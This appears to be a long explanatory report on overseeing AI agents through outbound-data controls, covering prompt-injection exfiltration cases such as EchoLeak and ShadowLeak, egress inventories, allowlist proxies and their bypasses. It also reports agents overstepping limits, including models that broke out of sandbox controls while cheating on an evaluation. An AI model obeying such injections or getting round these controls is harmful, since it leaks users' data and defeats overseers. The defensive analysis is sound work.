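# Controlling outbound data as the main way to oversee autonomous AI agents

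## Why watch what leaves an agent

One way to oversee autonomous AI agents is to control the data they send out. The overseer sets rules about which data may leave, where it may go and, in stricter versions, where it came from, and ordinary software enforces them. The overseer does not try to judge whether each action is well meant. This approach has drawn a lot of attention since 2025, as companies have connected language models to mailboxes, code repositories and the open web.

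### What an agent is, and how one goes wrong

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and calls software tools to carry out a task. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrids of AI models and traditional software. It divides the tools into those that retrieve information, such as a file search, and those that change something, such as an email sender.

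The model only produces text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The program around the model passes it the conversation so far. If the model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. But the program does not have to run the tool, so outbound control can act after the model makes a request and before that request has any effect on the world.

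Agents that write and run code usually do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the code can reach. A typical sandbox is a virtual computer in the cloud with restricted or no internet access.

The running example in this report is adapted from Costa and colleagues. A user asks an office assistant to summarise recent emails on Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. The assistant searches the mailbox, reads the emails, writes the summary and calls the email tool. But one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to ignore the request and send messages from this mailbox to a stranger's address.

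That instruction is a prompt injection, meaning text in material the agent reads that the model treats as instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection works because the user's request and the stranger's email end up in one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably weight each part by its source.

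Real injections are often subtler than "ignore the request". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one that outside researchers reported in 2025. The injection reads like a colleague's follow-up about restructuring materials, and mentions in passing that the assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, it worked half the time. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a flaw in a real office assistant, EchoLeak, through which a single email made Microsoft Copilot leak files.

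Egress is data leaving the environment in which an agent runs. A source is a place where data enters the agent, such as a mailbox. A sink is an operation through which data leaves the agent or takes effect, such as sending an email. Some tools are both. A web search brings pages in, but it also sends out a query that someone at the other end may be able to read.

Confidentiality concerns who may learn a piece of data, and integrity concerns who may have influenced it. The two vary independently. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a company database returns confidential and trustworthy material, while a search of the public web returns material that is neither. Most of the user's mailbox is private, but anyone can add to it.

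### The argument and its premises

Stripped down, the case for outbound control goes like this:

1. To affect anyone outside its own environment, an agent must usually send something: a message, a file, a web request, a command to another system.
2. Whatever it sends passes through software other than the model, and engineers can make that software refuse.
3. Software can apply a rule about data and destinations without any view of what the model was trying to do.

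An overseer can therefore limit the harm an agent does to outsiders, or with their help, without first learning to tell what the agent intends. If the office assistant's email tool sends only to the manager's address, the stranger gets nothing by email, however persuasive the hidden instruction was.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* applies this reasoning as engineering policy. It recommends limiting what an agent is able to do, through sandboxes and egress controls, because supervising its actions will always miss something. Its most striking evidence is an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25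 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, checking whether the action matched the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the upload regardless of intent or by keeping the credentials out of reach. Anthropic infers this from how such controls work; the 24 runs show only that the other defences failed on a single prompt.

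OpenAI reaches much the same conclusion because prompt injections are hard to detect. When an injection resembles an ordinary work email, recognising it is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to expose it. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-support worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it caps refunds.

A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that disclosure cannot always be undone. The guide advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Reviewing the logs afterwards may not help much because, as Anthropic observes, the record of a successful theft can look like any other authorised request.

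This argument rests on premises that could be false. One is that harm requires sending, which is true only for some harms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and attempted changes to a live production database. The agents sent commands in those cases, but the damage did not come from data reaching the wrong people. Similarly, if the hidden instruction in the Project X email made the assistant falsely report that the project is on schedule, the manager would be deceived even though all the data went to the right recipient.

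Using software to block outbound data assumes that the overseer knows every way out and that the agent cannot get around the software. A rule about destinations also assumes that the destination determines who ends up with the data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a list of permitted destinations that included Anthropic's own service, which the product needed to function. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to someone else's account on that service. The upload went through because the address was on the list. Anthropic has since closed the gap, but the general difficulty of tying a destination to a recipient remains.

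Rules about data also raise the question of whether software can recognise restricted material after a model has rewritten it. A good summary of a confidential email may share almost no wording with the original. Some methods avoid this question by labelling data at its source and keeping the label attached as the data moves, but they have drawbacks of their own. The argument for controlling outbound data matters in practice only if agents can still do useful work under such rules and whoever grants exceptions does so sensibly.

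### Manipulation, mistakes and unintended goals

An agent may try to send data where it should not go because it was manipulated by something it read, because it made a mistake, or because it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The office assistant could obey the hidden instruction. It could mistakenly send the summary to a client who shares the manager's first name. Or, if training had led it to pursue high ratings by any means, it could look for a way into the system that records them.

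Such mistakes are ordinary. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another prepared to post a script on an outside code-sharing service so it could share it for debugging. Neither agent had a hostile purpose. Anthropic distinguishes "overeager" agents, which understand the user's goal but exceed their authority in pursuing it, from agents that misjudge what an action will affect. This distinction makes little difference for an outbound control.

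Unintended goals looked more hypothetical until recently. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. That July, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a security evaluation bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions that no human directed.

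Outbound control is appealing partly because it responds to every case in the same way, by blocking the transfer. How well the block holds depends on what is behind the transfer. A plain refusal will often stop a mistaken agent, because it isn't trying to get around the block. An outsider who plants an injection is trying to, but has to prepare the attack in advance and work through whatever tools the agent has. An agent with its own goal searches from inside the boundary, can try one route after another, and may know the system better than the people who built the controls. A control that stops every injected email in a test may therefore do badly against a capable agent that is trying to get out. The categories also blur, since an overeager agent that meets a refusal may start looking for another route.

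### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Much of the current interest in outbound control comes from Willison's argument about the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three by placing instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. The office assistant gets all three from a mailbox.

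Willison's post lists 14 reports of such attacks on commercial products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app, between April 2023 and February 2025. It also lists three more from the weeks before he wrote it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the observation into a design rule. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all of them should not run autonomously, and requires a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta works through the options for an email assistant:

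| What the assistant gives up | What that means in practice |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment, with no sensitive data in reach |
| Free communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

Meta's rule is broader than the trifecta, which covers only data theft, because it also includes the power to "change state". Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but later added a correction to the post. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, and he noted that this combination can do harm even when there is no private data to steal. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages might also be able to delete files.

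A larger limitation is that both arguments address only manipulation. Meta states that its rule is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. An agent that makes a mistake or pursues a goal of its own can leak private data without reading a malicious email, as long as it has access to the data and a way to send it out. According to OpenAI's enterprise guide, access to sensitive data combined with external sending "creates a disclosure path", whatever else the agent reads.

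### Why the way out is usually the first thing to go

Of the three elements, security writers most often propose cutting the outward channel. An office assistant cannot summarise the user's email without access to private data, and it cannot read mail from strangers, a good part of most people's inboxes, without seeing untrusted content. Willison wrote in June 2026 that the channel for stealing data is "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making the system far less useful. Vendors seem to have reached the same view by experience, since they usually fixed the flaws on his 2025 list by closing the outward channel.

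The other candidate, filtering out malicious instructions, had a poor record when Meta published its rule. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had just tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt, and had beaten most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were close to zero. Defences have improved since. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in a mode that screens each action. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

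Blocking outbound data makes an agent less useful, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, shows. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting "deterministically disables" tools an attacker could use to extract data, so no model has to judge whether a request looks suspicious. Web browsing falls back on stored copies of pages, which may be stale or missing. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, states that ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis and that deep research and agent mode stop working. OpenAI recommends the setting for people and organisations with sensitive data, not for everyone. It does not promise that the setting makes leaks impossible, and a prompt injection in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer.

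Cutting ChatGPT off from the outside world completely makes it safer largely by making it less of an agent, as the loss of agent mode suggests. The office assistant couldn't do its job under such a block either, because its task ends with sending an email. It needs a limit on who it can email, similar to Meta's trusted recipients, that allows the manager's address and blocks the stranger's. That rule defeats the hidden instruction as written, but it covers only the email tool, and Willison calls the ways a tool might carry data out "almost limitless". For example, data can leave when the agent loads an image from a website or when the user clicks a link.

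## Listing every way data can leave

Security engineers have used the term "complete mediation" since the 1970s to mean that every attempt to use a protected resource goes through a check, including during start-up, maintenance and recovery. A limit on the email tool alone does not meet this standard. The standard is demanding for outbound data because one forgotten path can undo the checks on all the others. The overseer's first job is therefore to list every path out of the agent and, for each one, a component on that path that can inspect the data and block it.

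Two published lists give a starting point. Kim and colleagues describe agents along seven dimensions, four of which (actions, tools, memory and the user interface) point to places where data can leave. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and files the agent produces. Neither list has a separate entry for the call to the model, although an agent built on a commercial model sends the conversation so far to the provider at every step.

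### Which component can see what

The most obvious way for data to leave is through a network connection that the agent's code opens from the sandbox. The operating system and the company's firewall can both identify the connection's destination. Encryption usually hides the content from the firewall, unless the company routes traffic through a proxy that decrypts and forwards it.

Before most connections, the computer has to look up the numeric address behind a name such as example.com, and that query can reach a server run by the name's owner. The query may carry some information out even if the firewall then blocks the connection. It may bypass a web proxy, but it will pass through the company's own name server if the sandbox has to use that server.

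An email tool can read the recipient and the text, but the firewall can detect only a connection to a mail service. Similarly, when an agent pushes code to a repository, the program making the push and the company hosting the repository can read the contents, but the firewall can detect only traffic to a familiar host. A push can also include the project's history, so it may send out a password that a programmer deleted months ago.

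Data can leave through shared storage and caches when an agent writes it there and someone else reads it later. The storage service can check who has access to a folder, but a firewall detects nothing unusual. A service that supplies software packages to a sandbox is another channel of this kind, and one such service was involved in the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

Persistent memory, the notes an agent keeps from one session to the next, is harder to monitor. No data leaves when the agent writes a note; it leaves in a later session, perhaps with different tools or a different audience, and only the memory software has access to both steps. Memory was part of the attack route in a Copilot flaw that Microsoft has since patched, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

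Messages between agents pass through whatever program coordinates the agents. In a healthcare workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to another agent had contained the patient's complete medical record. They then tested five models, all now old, on 1,000 scenarios. Data the task did not require appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of multi-agent runs, and in the final answer in 27.2%. At least one of the three channels they measured leaked in 68.9% of runs, so an overseer who read only the final answers would have missed about three in five of the runs that leaked.

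The final answer reaches the user through a chat window or a similar application. That application receives the whole answer before the user does and may act on it, for example by fetching an image that the answer refers to.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw mentioned earlier, used this behaviour. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and disclosed it that June. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public material and do not reproduce it themselves. They note that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so an inventory of its sending tools would have missed this path.

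An outsider sent a Copilot user an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions and wrote confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The application fetched the image automatically, and the request carried the details out without the user clicking on anything.

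Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites for images. The attack got past all three. The third failure matters most for an inventory, because the path did have a check on its destination. But one of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that fetches pages on request, and whoever approved it had not traced where that service could send data. The service forwarded the data to the attacker's server.

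The flaw put at risk whatever Copilot could read on the user's behalf, including potentially sensitive information from connected Microsoft 365 services. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it knew of no real attacks. Reddy and Gujral also describe changes that strip some links and embedded images from outside content.

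Security researchers already knew that displayed content could carry data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that let attackers hide data in a link, though the user had to click the link for the data to leave. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

Microsoft kept the feature and has had to revisit the problem several times. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another flaw in June 2026. According to TechRadar, the relay this time was Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was also on the approved list. In December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more ways to make Copilot leak data without a click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data left through an image address,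 a link to a saved file, or code, and that a documented block on traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November, again with no known attacks. This record suggests that fixing one attack at a time leaves the path open. Amazon's remedy is more thorough, but users lose their links.

### The inventory for the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant can also search the web, save files to a shared drive, keep notes between sessions and hand subtasks to another agent. Its inventory might look like this:

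| Path | Data that could travel on it | Who receives it | Where software can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool | The summary, quoted emails, attachments | Everyone in the recipient fields, including copies | The email tool, before it sends |
| Web searches and page requests | Project details in the search terms or page address | The search company or the site's owner | The web tool, or a proxy |
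| Other direct connections | Any file or text the assistant's code can read | Whoever runs the server | The sandbox's network settings, or the firewall |
| Name lookups | Short pieces of text within a name | The name's owner | The company's name server |
| Images and link previews in the answer | Anything the assistant has read | The server at that address, and any server behind it | The chat application, before display |
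| Links the user may click | The same | The site's owner | The chat application, before display |
| Shared drive | Drafts and copies of emails | Everyone with access to the folder | The storage service, on saving or sharing |
| Persistent memory | Notes on Project X | Later sessions and their audiences | The memory software, on writing or reading |
| Other agents | Whole emails attached to a subtask | The other agent and its operator | The program that passes the messages |
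| Calls to the model | The request and every email the assistant reads | The model provider | The program around the model, before it adds the text |
| Logs and usage reports | Tool inputs, error messages, email text | The software vendor or a monitoring company | The logging software, or the firewall |
| Final answer | Anything the assistant has read | The user, and anyone who can open the conversation | The chat application |

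A coding agent would need another row for repositories. The table also omits covert channels, such as the timing of requests, because a list of ordinary paths cannot capture them well.

Restricting email to the manager's address covers one of the twelve rows. Calls to the model are a special case because refusing them all would stop the assistant. For these calls, the company can only choose a provider it trusts and limit what each call contains.

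### What counts as leaving

Whether some of these rows belong in the table depends on where the overseer draws the boundary. If it surrounds a single process (one running program), saving a file counts as data leaving, because another program could upload that file. If it surrounds the machine, the save is internal. If it surrounds the company, the email to the manager is internal too. But if it surrounds the user, that email is an outflow, and a summary that quotes a note from the user's doctor has gone to the wrong person even though it never left the company.

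A company's own machines are a poor boundary for the inventory when the agent runs on someone else's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A malicious email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it out by visiting a web address that contained it. The request came from the provider's servers, so it could be missing from both the user's browser and the employer's monitoring tools. A company using such a service can list this route in its inventory, but only the provider can block the request.

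The choice of boundary also affects how to read published leak rates. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a message between two agents in the same system as a leak if it contains data that the task did not need. They argue that internal messages end up in logs and data stores that others may access, and that privacy law limits internal sharing too. This standard is reasonable for a hospital, but the 68.8% figure does not measure how often outsiders obtained data. An overseer concerned only with outsiders would get a lower number from the same runs.

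A tight boundary gives the overseer more places to refuse a transfer, but it also means more harmless transfers are refused. A wide boundary means trusting everything inside it, including services that forward data elsewhere, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak. It seems better to note which boundaries each path crosses than to choose one boundary for the whole inventory.

### Checking the list against traffic

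An inventory that engineers compile from design documents contains only the paths they thought of. To test it, they can put a unique marker in each source, such as one made-up phrase in an email and another in a file, and record everything that goes out while the agent does ordinary work. They then search the recording for the markers, add up the bytes sent to each destination, and look for destinations missing from the inventory.

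In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) tested xAI's coding agent this way. On a 12 GB repository of files that the model never read, calls to the model carried about 192 KB, while a separate storage channel carried 5.10 GiB before cereblab stopped recording. In another run, cereblab told the agent not to open any files, then rebuilt the whole repository from the captured upload, including the marker in an unopened file. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting made no difference, because it controlled whether xAI trained on the data, not whether the data left the machine (The Hacker News, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes a user who reported that running the tool in their home directory uploaded their password database, documents and photos.

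cereblab at first wrongly concluded that the large uploads had failed, because an early measurement of one process showed less than 1 MB going out. A second process was handling the uploads, and some of the data went straight to Google's storage servers without passing through the xAI address that cereblab was watching.

The recorder has to be placed where no component can bypass it. When Chaser Systems, a network security vendor, measured the traffic of coding editors, some components ignored the editor's proxy setting. The company used a proxy that intercepts traffic even when a program isn't configured to use it. The Grok Build test relied on a proxy setting, so it proves that the uploads happened but cannot rule out other traffic that bypassed the proxy.

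Overseers need to record an agent's traffic as well as read its answers, because an agent can send out private data and still give an answer that looks harmless. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) gave a small model web pages with hidden instructions to send out private data. The model did so in 423 of 480 runs, and its final answer looked harmless in 95% of those. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, nothing went to the attacker's server. That clean result is partly due to the design, since the experimenters knew which address to watch and an overseer usually won't. They also recorded only web requests, so they would have missed data sent through name lookups.

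The agent's own log can be compared with the network record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what such logs can hold, including tool calls, memory operations and messages between agents. If the network record shows a transfer with no matching tool call, this suggests that data is leaving by a path outside the model's control, as with Grok Build's uploads. If a web request appears in the agent's log but not in the network record, this suggests that the network recorder is in the wrong place. When the two disagree, the network record is usually safer to trust, because Wang and colleagues found few reports of agent logs that would reveal tampering.

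Matching destinations to rows takes some judgement. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that agents often reach models through resellers and relays, and that some of the hosts involved also carry traffic unrelated to AI. Its detector treats a connection to such a host as weak evidence at most on its own.

A clean test covers only the paths the agent used that day. It is weak evidence of what the agent would do if it received a hostile instruction or were looking for a way out. The paths can also change without anyone installing anything. The Hacker News reports that xAI stopped Grok Build's uploads on 13 July 2026 by changing a setting on its own servers. The upload code was still in a later version, so xAI could turn uploads back on the same way.

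## Blocking network traffic except to approved destinations

Once the overseer has listed the ways data can leave, the safest policy for network connections is to block all except the few that the agent's work needs. Engineers call this default-deny egress. Blocking only known bad addresses is much weaker, because an attacker can register a new one at any time.

The policy matters most for coding agents because they write and run their own programs, which can open network connections without going through an email tool or a chat window. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by a team that tests AI systems by attacking them, lists network limits as one of three mandatory controls. The other two stop an agent from writing files outside its working folder and from changing its own configuration.

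### Closing the direct route

Claude Code's sandbox is an example of such a barrier. On Linux, each command the model runs gets a private network with no connection to the real one. On macOS, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to a proxy. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox, so the agent's code can send it requests but cannot directly change the proxy's rules. The sandbox also stops commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files, since a command that could edit them could grant itself more access.

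The operating system has to enforce the barrier because, as NVIDIA explains, the agent program can check a command before running it but cannot control anything the command starts. The barrier also stops components that ignore the proxy setting, like those in Chaser Systems' test, because the proxy is their only way out.

The proxy compares each requested name with an allowlist, which starts empty. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar proxy for the company's coding agent, Codex. When that proxy is on, commands cannot reach an outside host until someone adds a rule allowing it, and deny rules override allow rules.

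Name lookups can leak data too, so they need their own control. NVIDIA recommends letting the sandbox use only trusted name servers. Claude Code's proxy goes further and looks up a name only after confirming that it is on the allowlist.

An approved domain name can also resolve to an unexpected address, such as that of a service on the user's own machine. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code has refused names that resolve only to local addresses; before that, the proxy connected to any address the name resolved to. Codex makes a similar check and also refuses private company addresses. But the owner of a name can change its address between the check and the connection. OpenAI calls its check "best-effort" and advises anyone who expects hostile name servers to add controls lower in the network.

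The agent's code also shouldn't hold real passwords or access tokens. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead, and the proxy swaps in the real token only on requests to hosts the user has named. A leaked placeholder is useless to a thief. The user has to list each secret, though, because by default a sandboxed command can read most of the computer, including credential files. Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts work.

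The last component is a log of blocked requests. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on code in a temporary machine, adds the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it to the pull request, the page for reviewing the proposed change. Reviewers will probably see them there, as GitHub intends. OpenAI says Codex can export a record of each proxy decision to a company's monitoring system, but the export is off by default.

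### What the proxy can decide from a name

Because most web traffic is encrypted, the proxy can usually detect only the host's name, the port, the time and the number of bytes. With this information, it can allow or refuse a host but can't distinguish a download from an upload, one repository from another, or the company's account from a stranger's.

Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies, and that hostname may be wrong. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could exploit this to reach hosts that are not on the approved list.

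The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to apply finer rules. It presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. It can then check the path (the part of the address after the host name), the method (whether the request fetches or submits something) and the account. GitHub's *Network Permissions*, the documentation for its agent workflows, compares this to a man-in-the-middle attack and advises using it only where path rules are necessary. A decrypting proxy handles every password and document in readable form, and some programs refuse its certificate. Claude Code's decryption setting is still experimental and only swaps credentials, without filtering content.

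A proxy that restricts request methods must also refuse any traffic it cannot read. Codex has a read-only network mode that permits only requests for fetching or checking. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), this mode disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose tunnelling protocol, because the proxy cannot inspect the traffic inside an encrypted tunnel. A read-only mode can still let data out, since the EchoLeak attack needed only a request to fetch an image.

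### How narrow to make a rule

| What the rule restricts | Example | Does the proxy have to decrypt? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Only the package registry | No | Uploads, and every account on that host |
| Path | Only one project's folder | Yes | Uploads to that folder |
| Method | Only downloads | Yes | Data in the address |
| Account | Only the company's own login | Usually | Anything the account shares with outsiders |
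| Program | Only the package installer | No | Anything the installer can send |
| Task | Only sites relevant to this errand | No | Sites that the judge of relevance wrongly admits |

Network rules work best in combination. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, limits each approved destination to specific programs and can also restrict the request method and path. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may fetch data from a service but not post to it.

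In auto mode, Claude Code can also grant access to hosts for only as long as a single command runs. The model names the hosts the command needs, and a second model reviews them along with the command. This access is narrower than a standing list, but it relies on a model's judgement of the request, which outbound control was meant to avoid. A company can prevent this by locking the list of approved hosts.

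Even a host rule can mean different things in different products. An entry for example.com covers every subdomain in Copilot's firewall but only that exact host in Codex. An entry for *.example.com includes example.com itself in GitHub's agent workflows but not in Codex. A company that copies its list from one product to another could allow more hosts without noticing.

### Building the list from traffic

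Few overseers can write a complete list of approved destinations in advance. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error". GitHub recommends starting with a minimal list, running the job, checking the log for blocked requests and adding the destinations the job needs.

Claude Code's local sandbox prompts the user when a command needs to reach a new host, and the user can approve the host for the session or permanently. NVIDIA objects to remembered approvals because one legitimate approval can let a later attack through, but it also worries that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Its compromise is to permit routine traffic through a tight allowlist, ask the user each time about everything else, and block a company-wide list of destinations that no user can override.

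The log can include traffic the job doesn't need. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a guide from November 2026, collects reports of agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models that tried to contact invented Alibaba Cloud addresses. One user counted 16 such requests in a session where the agent was supposed to fetch a documentation page. The cause is unclear. An allowlist generated automatically from that week's log would have included a storage service that any Alibaba customer can use. Someone needs to match each entry to a part of the job before approving it.

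Who can add destinations to the approved list also matters. Since April 2026, organisations using Copilot's agent have been able to set one list for all their repositories and stop each repository's administrators from adding to it. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) notes that those administrators still make every choice by default.

### A coding agent with one registry and one repository

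Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in a private repository called "payments". The agent needs to install software packages, read the repository and submit its changes. The company could set it up like this:

1. A setup script installs the known packages before the agent starts. The company then removes the script's credentials and its wider network access.
2. The agent's commands have no direct route out and no name server. They can reach only the proxy.
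3. For new packages, the proxy allows one path on the company's own package mirror. It accepts downloads only, and only from the package installer.
4. For code, a gateway outside the sandbox holds the real access token. It lets the agent read "payments" and push to one branch.
5. The proxy refuses and logs everything else.

The program around the model still has to contact the model provider, but it does so from outside the sandbox, so the agent's commands don't need access to the provider's address.

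| What the agent's code tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Download a package from the mirror | It works |
| Publish a package to the mirror | The proxy refuses the method |
| Post a file to an unknown server | The proxy refuses the host |
| Look up a name with data hidden in it | The lookup goes nowhere |
| Push a bug fix to its own branch | It works |
| Push the code to a stranger's repository on the same site | The gateway refuses the repository |
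| Push a file containing a customer's details to its own branch | It works |

The last row is a leak if some of the people who can read the repository should not see those details. No rule about destinations will catch it, because the destination is correct, so the overseer would have to inspect the content. Anthropic warns more generally that any setup that allows outbound traffic can still leak data the agent can read. The mirror and the gateway are also programs that the agent can reach and perhaps attack.

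### When strangers share an approved host

Most users will start from a supplier's preset list, and these lists are broad. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists the domains that Claude Code's cloud version allows by default, including every subdomain of amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, as well as gist.github.com, where GitHub users post snippets of text. OpenAI's preset for common dependencies includes github.com, azure.com and google.com. The equivalent preset for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, includes those three and amazonaws.com, according to Kiro.

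The suppliers do this because a lot of software comes from these places. But anyone can open an account with Amazon, Google or GitHub, so approving one of these hosts means approving everyone who can receive data there. A rule that blocks a stranger's server may not block storage that the same stranger rents from Amazon. The Claude Cowork flaw described earlier worked this way, with Anthropic's own service as the shared host.

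The remedy is to tie each request to the operator's own account. Claude Code's cloud version does this for GitHub. The sandbox holds only a limited credential, which a dedicated proxy checks and exchanges for the user's real token. The agent can push only to the branch it is working on, and its GitHub API requests can reach only the repositories the user attached to the session. Anthropic does not describe a similar account restriction for the Amazon and Google addresses on the same list.

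Hiding the operator's credentials from an agent is not enough to limit it to the operator's account. Claude Code's local proxy can re-sign requests to Amazon with the user's real keys, so the agent never handles them. But Anthropic notes that this doesn't affect requests signed with other, unmasked credentials, so it wouldn't stop a malicious script from using its own keys to a stranger's account. To restrict uploads to the operator's account, the proxy must refuse or replace any credential that isn't the operator's and refuse uploads that need no credential.

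Limiting traffic to approved accounts takes separate work for every service, because each one identifies accounts differently. Sometimes the overseer can use a simpler method. Many storage services give each customer's storage its own host name, so the overseer can list that exact name instead of a wildcard. The overseer can also replace a public registry with a private mirror.

Even when an agent can send data only to the right account, the wrong people may be able to see it there. If "payments" were public, a push bound to that account would publish the customer's details to everyone. For apps in Lockdown Mode, OpenAI recommends enabling actions that change something only if the results are visible just to trusted people, even when the company trusts the app.

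### Agents that browse the web

A short list of approved hosts suits a coding agent better than an assistant whose job is to read the web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that lists of trusted sites are not enough, because many trusted sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere and strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

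OpenAI therefore checks the whole address. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses that it finds on the public web. ChatGPT may automatically fetch an address that exactly matches one of these. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. If the office assistant tried to load an image whose address contained details of Project X, the address would fail the check because the crawler would never have found it.

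The check cleverly avoids judging the site or the agent's motives. It does not make the page's content trustworthy, nor does OpenAI claim that it does. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported the original problem in 2023, calls the check a significant improvement. The researcher adds that small leaks remain possible because the agent's choice among public addresses can carry a little information. An earlier version of the check was missing from ChatGPT's apps for Mac and iPhone, so a good check may not protect every product.

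OpenAI's Lockdown Mode serves only stored pages. OpenAI extended it from business plans to personal accounts in June 2026. It has no effect on Codex's network access, and in company-managed workspaces it doesn't automatically turn off connected apps. An administrator who assumes it covers either one could leave a route for data to get out.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's browser limits its agent by task. Each task has one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. For example, an agent buying ingredients for a recipe might read the recipe site and act on the grocery site. Data from either could go only to the grocery site, and a bank site where the user is logged in would be in neither set. Any web address the model writes itself must also be a known public one.

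A model decides which sites are relevant to the task without seeing any web content that could manipulate it. Chrome then enforces that decision in ordinary software, so the block is firm, but the list of sites still depends on a judgement about the user's purpose. Google's first version was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports tests from early 2026 in which, for several agentic browsers, the separation between sites was only as strong as the browser's resistance to prompt injection.

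### Defaults, gaps and silent failures

The main coding agents start from quite different positions:

| Product | Default for the agent's commands | What the network limits leave out |
|---|---|---|
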